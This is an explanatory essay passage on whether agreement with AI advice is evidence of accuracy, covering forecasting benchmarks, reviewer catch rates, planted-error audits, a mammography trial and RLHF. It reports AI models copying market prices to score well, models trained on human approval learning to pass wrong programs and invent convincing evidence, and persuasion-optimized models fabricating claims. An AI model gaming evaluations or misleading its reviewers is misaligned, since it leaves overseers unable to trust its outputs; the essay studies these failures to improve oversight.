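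The Bitcoin question asked about the network's computing power, which many participants may have confused with Bitcoin's price. The overconfident assistant's very high numbers happened to help on that question. Without it, people with the well-built assistant did significantly better than those with the overconfident one, but the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results.

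Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that even the overconfident assistant helped because talking a question through in numbers makes people think harder, whatever the quality of the numbers. People may also have rejected its wildest suggestions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant. It also had no group working alone, so the assistants could in principle have made people's forecasts worse than they would have been with no help. The researchers also removed the most extreme 5 per cent of errors at each end, which may have hidden some of the damage from the overconfident assistant.

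The overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate on average but made the group less accurate, probably because it pushed many people in the same direction, as the shared suggestions did in the labelling experiment. When the researchers used medians to represent each group and left out the Bitcoin question, the error was 0.11 with the well-built assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant.

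A company that judged the overconfident assistant by comparing customers' forecasts made with and without it could truthfully report a 28 per cent improvement. The company could learn something from that figure about the effect of having an assistant to talk to, but very little about whether to believe the assistant's forecasts. Agreement with the assistant would be an even poorer guide, because a customer who accepted its migrant figure would have raised the agreement score while making a wildly inaccurate forecast.

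### When the AI has seen the crowd's answer

Human forecasts can also influence the AI's. Researchers often compare AI forecasters with a human crowd, using either the average forecast on a website such as Metaculus or the price in a *prediction market*. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of roughly 70 per cent. An AI that can see the price can match the crowd by repeating it.

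A model can match a betting market's forecast by copying its price, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls "piggybacking on human forecasts". The price may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it with a search engine. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that matched their forecast might have reasoned well or read their comments.

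The problem is worst if evaluators also use the price as the answer key. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a benchmark that regularly gives AIs new questions about the future, half of them about events that people are already forecasting on markets and similar sites. Waiting for every answer could take years. In the original design, the benchmark therefore scored open market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, and replaced that score once the outcome was known. Suppose the price is 70 per cent, and the event later happens:

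| | Score while the question is open | Score after the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| **AI that copies the price (70%)** | 0 | 0.09 |
| **AI that forecasts 90% from its own research** | 0.04 | 0.01 |

While a question is open, an AI that copies the crowd's forecast gets a perfect score, and a better forecaster is penalised for disagreeing. Karger and colleagues defend scoring against the crowd by arguing that its forecasts approach the truth as the deadline nears. That is reasonable for a provisional score, but such a score can't show that an AI is more accurate than the crowd.

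AI models do sometimes copy the forecasts they are shown. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger named GPT-4.5 as the best model they had tested. The ForecastBench team also found that when GPT-4.5 was given the market forecasts, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them, and it submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment quotes these figures in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the figures come from the benchmark team.

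According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, the benchmark's tournament ranking now subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same question. An AI can then rank above the market only by forecasting more accurately than the market does. Paleka and colleagues had recommended measuring AIs by this edge over the crowd, which makes it safe to show them the market price. The subtraction also adjusts for difficulty. Raw scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would average 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.0475 on events with a 5 per cent chance.

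Dominus also worked out what an AI would score by submitting the price it was shown. The benchmark reports results on an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| **ForecastBench's own test models, price hidden** | 51.5 |
| **The same models, price shown** | 68.1 |
| **Copying the shown price exactly** | 70.9 |
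| **Superforecasters** | 75.6 |
| **Cassi, the top AI system** | 76.6 |

The test models did hardly better than guessing without the market price and respectably when they saw it, but they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

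The superforecasters had also seen the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." In the terms used for doctors, both sets of forecasts are advised decisions. Comparing them is a fair way to test who adds more information to the price, but it doesn't show how well either side would forecast without seeing the price.

The distinction has become more important as AI scores have caught up with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, with little chance to update. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Neither the claim nor the objection shows how much of the AIs' performance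 comes from the market price.

Another precaution is to compare forecasts from the same date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the market price on the day its training data ended, as well as with the closing price. The earlier price keeps the crowd from scoring better only because it had months more news. But if nobody had bet by that day, the study uses the market's opening probability, which is 50 per cent unless the market's creator changes it, and is not a crowd forecast. The model may also have seen the earlier price in training.

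Metaculus runs its own tournaments for AI forecasters, judging them by outcomes and against a separate human team. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024) explains that each question stays open for 24 hours, only the last forecast counts, and the organisers compare the best bots with professional forecasters after all the questions have resolved. The short window leaves little time for a crowd forecast to form on the question, though a bot could still look up a similar one elsewhere. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals came out ahead in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the gap in one quarter could have been chance, and that they still led individual bots on Metaculus's current leaderboard.

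### When AIs join the crowd

A crowd forecast is an independent benchmark for an AI only if it reflects human judgment alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that top humans and AIs now compete on the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, and that a few leading human forecasters no longer feel confident of beating the bots. Market traders can also consult a chatbot before they trade. If AI forecasts feed into a market price or crowd average, an AI's agreement with that number is partly agreement with AI forecasts.

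The size of the effect depends on how much weight the AIs have. Suppose the humans' average forecast is 60 per cent, the AIs all forecast 80, and the AIs make up 30 per cent of the crowd. The crowd's forecast is then 66, so the AIs are 14 points from it instead of 20, and their squared distance roughly halves.

When AIs join a crowd of human forecasters, an AI looks better than it should if evaluators reward closeness to the crowd, but it can look worse than it should if they reward beating the crowd. Suppose an event happens, and the AI's Brier score is 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the humans alone and about 0.12 for the mixed crowd. The AIs have cut their own lead over the crowd by more than a third by improving its forecast.

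Waiting for the outcome fixes the first problem but not the second, because a comparison with people needs forecasts that people made without AI. Organisers could keep AI accounts out of the average, or use a separate panel, as Metaculus does with its professional forecasters. They would also have to ask whether panel members had consulted an AI.

### Where outcomes come late or never

A hospital can copy the part of these experiments that measures influence, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Abeliuk and colleagues needed only two randomly chosen groups to estimate how much the machine influenced people. Their 14 per cent figure doesn't apply to hospitals, since it comes from volunteers who looked at a simple trend model on a chart.

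The copying test also works without outcomes. If an AI reads the doctor's notes before it suggests a diagnosis, evaluators can also score a trivial program that repeats the diagnosis in the notes. For a sepsis model, the trivial program could flag every patient whose doctor has already ordered antibiotics. If the AI doesn't match a panel's verdicts better than the trivial program does, its agreement with doctors is no evidence of diagnostic skill.

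Accuracy is harder to measure for treatment decisions, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on a different treatment. Diagnoses are closer to forecasts, since a biopsy or a later scan can confirm many of them. If that takes years, an expert panel's diagnosis can serve as a provisional answer, as the market price did for open forecasting questions. The hospital should then follow a random sample of cases until the truth is known and check how often the panel was right.

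Some questions never resolve, such as whether "Mistrust or Skepticism" was the right label for a remark about vaccines. Researchers can still measure how much an AI's suggestion changed people's choice of label, but they would have to define what makes one label better than another before calling the change an improvement.

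## When is agreement reached after advice still evidence?

Advice is supposed to change minds. If an AI notices that a patient's kidneys are failing and the doctor changes the prescription, the advice has served its purpose, and it seems perverse to discard the case as contaminated. A doctor who reads the AI's reasons and confirms them in the patient's record has also tested the recommendation, perhaps more thoroughly than a doctor who decided alone in thirty seconds.

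Decisions that doctors make without seeing the AI's advice are also a poor standard. In the Cedars-Sinai study, when the AI's recommendation differed from the physician's, experts more often preferred the AI's, so a good AI can have a low blind agreement rate because its recommendations are better. If the hospital will never use the AI without a doctor, it may not need to know what either would do alone, because patients only receive the joint decision.

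A doctor's approval of an AI's recommendation is evidence for it only to the extent that the doctor would have refused a wrong one. A count of approvals doesn't show how often the doctor would have done so.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Two reviewers each approve 95 per cent of its right answers, but one catches 90 per cent of its errors and the other catches 10 per cent.

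| Out of 100 answers | Reviewer who catches 90% of errors | Reviewer who catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers approved** | 76 | 76 |
| **Wrong answers approved** | 2 | 18 |
| **Agreement rate** | 78% | 94% |
| **Chance that an approved answer is right** | 97% | 81% |
| **Chance that a rejected answer is wrong** | 82% | 33% |

The careful reviewer's approval should raise our confidence in an answer from 80 to 97 per cent. The careless reviewer agrees with the AI more often, but their approval should hardly change our confidence.

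The general rule is Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of right answers approved / share of wrong answers approved)

If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. A careful reviewer who approves 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.10 when they approve, which gives 38 to 1. A careless reviewer who approves 95 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, which gives about 4.2 to 1. If a reviewer approves right and wrong answers equally often, the odds stay at 4 to 1, so their approval is not evidence that the answer is right.

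The formula applies whether or not the reviewer saw the advice first. Seeing the advice weakens agreement as evidence when it makes the reviewer approve more wrong answers, but it can strengthen it by helping them recognise right ones. Agreement after advice can therefore be strong evidence that an answer is right, although it is not evidence that the reviewer would have reached the answer alone.

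### Reasons that a reviewer can check

Agreement reached after advice can still be evidence if the person can check the AI's reasons. An AI might recommend stopping a drug and give the date and result of a kidney test. The doctor can open the result and would notice if it differed from what the AI reported. If the AI instead gives only a confidence of 94 per cent, a doctor who accepts the recommendation on that basis has deferred to the AI, and the approval adds no evidence beyond the AI's own confidence.

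*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way through, a person can check this only by solving the maze, but if the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it in seconds. The highlighted path can only confirm the answer, because if it hits a wall, another path may still exist.

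Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, which included predicting rearrest and choosing sepsis treatment, none clearly showed that the explanation had this effect. The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did the sorting themselves and had access to the published results. But it fits the earlier finding that images of what an AI had looked at barely helped clinicians spot a biased model. Such an image describes how the AI reached its answer, but the clinician still has to work out whether the answer is right.

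Review works well when the reviewer already knows the facts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 draft notes in which the AI had made one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It adds that omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

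People also change their minds for reasons they can't check. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a particular answer. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more often than human persuaders who were paid to succeed. The model raised their accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered their accuracy when it argued for wrong ones.

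The style of an argument gives some clue to whether it is true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models used more mathematics and more general principles when arguing for true answers than for false ones. But in one of its analyses, flattery was the only technique that predicted success.

Even an accurate reason may be incomplete. An AI can cite a real kidney test result from March and leave out a worse result from June. A doctor who confirms the March result has checked that statement, but has tested the recommendation only if they also looked for relevant information the AI had left out.

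### Time to check, and a reason to

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with a formula from the mathematics of searching:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the time spent checking, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer needs about 11.5 minutes to catch 90 per cent of errors and half a minute to catch 10 per cent. The two reviewers in the table could be the same doctor on a quiet day and a busy one.

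The stakes matter as well. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

κ / (c − R)

where c is the cost of a missed error and R the cost of fixing one that the reviewer finds, both in minutes. Suppose R is 10. If a missed error costs ten hours of work, the reviewer should check any AI that is wrong more than 0.85 per cent of the time. But often somebody else pays most of that cost. A reviewer who considers only the half-hour that falls on them would stop checking any AI with an error rate below 25 per cent, including the one in the table.

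Misplaced trust has a similar effect. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in AI-written company briefs and told it that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none. That experiment involved no people, but clinicians report something similar. In the survey in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, they said they verified about 70 per cent of AI-drafted text on average, and those who trusted the tools more verified less. They may have skipped the passages least likely to contain errors, but the survey couldn't determine this.

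Reviewers must also be free to reject the advice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, and it lists authority and protection by the organisation among reviewers' needs. Rejecting advice should also take no more effort than approving it, because the extra work changed people's answers in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

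### Planting errors to test the reviewers

These conditions make reviewers more likely to catch errors, but they don't show how many. An organisation can measure that by inserting errors of its own and counting how many the reviewers find.

Airports already do this with systems that add pictures of guns or bombs to the x-rays of real luggage (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require these systems, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too much. A hospital could alter some of its AI's recommendations in the same way, as long as the software intercepts each altered one after the reviewer decides and before it reaches a patient.

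If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 14 points. The hospital also has to measure how often the reviewer rejects right answers, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a reader can't work out from these figures alone how much to trust a paper that the best system passes.

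The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. A test with only inserted mistakes would have overstated how well the systems reviewed papers. The same applies to software. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with two kinds of planted defect in an AI coding agent's work, blatant ones that made the visible tests fail and silent ones that passed them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

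AI can help produce realistic errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had a language model put small bugs into correct programs for a programming course. They used the first version that still ran but failed a hidden test. The students saw that the tests had failed, so the exercise taught them to repair code and didn't measure whether they would have noticed the bugs unprompted.

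How often errors appear also matters, because people are more likely to miss rare things. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10 per cent of ordinary trials, and the students found it more often when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that contained one and gave feedback after each. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the researchers planted it. Planted errors can therefore make reviewers more alert to errors of the same kind, but a catch rate measured during a month of planting may not last after the planting stops.

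Lijo's model suggests another reason why a catch rate doesn't carry over from one AI to another. With the ten-hour cost above, a reviewer who spends the ideal amount of time catches 96 per cent of errors from an AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but only 58 per cent from one wrong 2 per cent of the time. The rate falls because long checks are no longer worthwhile when errors are so rare. An organisation that upgrades its AI should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate again.

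Real errors found later provide a check on the planted ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording whether people found each defect during review, after review or once the work was in use. If reviewers found 30 errors and other people later found 20 more, the reviewers caught at most 60 per cent, because some errors are never found.

### Judging the doctor and the AI together

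If the AI will always work with a doctor, the hospital can compare patient outcomes with and without the AI. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on the image and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Those radiologists' rate of agreement with the AI would have been contaminated, but the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

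| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether screening with AI was at most 20 per cent worse, and it passed. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

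The data in the table works out to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, so interval cancers are a better test than the number of cancers found at screening.

MASAI also supports the argument that unadvised judgement is not a gold standard. Two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up. This is a reason to use later diagnoses as the standard, but it doesn't make agreement after advice more accurate.

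A good joint result is also weak evidence of how well the AI would perform alone. In the table of two reviewers, patients would receive about 2 wrong decisions in 100 if the careful reviewer settled every rejected case correctly, and 20 in 100 without the reviewer. A hospital or regulator therefore can't use the pair's success to justify removing the reviewer.

Most organisations can't follow 100,000 people for two years. Lijo suggests doing the work with and without AI, having auditors check both sets of finished work for errors without knowing which is which, and comparing the errors with the time saved. If using the AI saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

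### When approval becomes the target

In the cases so far, the AI's answers stayed the same while reviewers judged them. Developers also use approval to shape the answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the AI to produce answers that this model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training models on human approval affects the value of that approval as evidence. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, which came with the model's argument for it, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew the right answers.

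| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, general human preferences** | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Questions, human judgements of similar answers** | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Programs, passing two simple tests** | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. By the odds formula, approval of a program could multiply the odds that the program was correct by at most 3.4 (1/0.296) before training and 2.1 after.

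The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazier. But the model now wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not training itself.

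The models were much smaller than today's, and a longer time limit might have helped the evaluators. The programming reward was also a substitute for human approval, although it matched the evaluators' judgements nearly as well as those judgements matched each other.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. This happens if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. The same holds if developers don't train the model but generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. It can happen even if correct answers score better on average.

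Suppose 80 per cent of an AI's drafts are right. Most of those score well with reviewers, and 4 of the 80 are outstanding. Most of the 20 wrong drafts score badly, but 6 are outstandingly persuasive. The AI writes several drafts and submits the one with the highest score:

| Drafts to choose from | Submitted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| **1** | 20% |
| **2** | 13% |
| **5** | 25% |
| **20** | 53% |

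Choosing from a few drafts removes the obviously bad ones. When the AI chooses from many, it nearly always has one that looks outstanding, and most of those are wrong. A developer who tested the method with two drafts would see a real improvement and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect twenty to do better.

Larger studies have found the same conflict between persuading and being right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covered 76,977 people in Britain and 17 language models, the training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for changing a stubborn simulated listener's beliefs about old court cases, and the number of claims it invented per conversation rose from about one to more than six.

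Users' ratings can also favour the less reliable assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy with or to get feedback on their writing. On a standard test of whether a model keeps to the truth when a user pushes back, the version told to put accuracy first was 82 per cent accurate, against 60 per cent for the ordinary version, but people found it less satisfying and less respectful. However, the versions told to flatter people did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one.

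A hospital that adjusts its AI's wording to reduce overrides is also selecting for approval. It would do better to choose between versions by their audited error rates.

### Objections that survive the advice

Because advice makes people more likely to agree, someone who still objects after reading it often has a good reason. But they may have misread the case or distrust computers, so an objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. In the table of two reviewers, 82 per cent of the careful reviewer's rejections were justified, but only a third of the careless one's.

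Cases where the reviewer overrides the AI deserve separate analysis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who overrides an AI's output and reports the problem to a clinical safety officer, who looks for patterns across reports. Ten objections in a month might go unnoticed in an agreement rate of 94 per cent. If eight of them concern patients taking the same two drugs, the hospital has found a fault it can fix. It helps to record whether the reviewer found a factual error, needed missing information or judged the case differently.

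Confirmed objections can even provide an estimate of the AI's error rate, if the hospital knows its reviewers' catch rate from planted errors:

AI's errors ≈ errors confirmed after an objection / catch rate

The careful reviewer finds 18 real errors in 100 answers and the careless one finds 2. Dividing by their catch rates, 0.9 and 0.1, gives an estimate of 20 errors in each case. Both estimates are correct, although the reviewers' agreement rates are 78 and 94 per cent respectively. The careless reviewer's estimate is sensitive to small errors in the catch rate, and would double if the true rate were 5 per cent instead of 10. Both estimates also assume that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If real errors are subtler, the AI is wrong more often than estimated.
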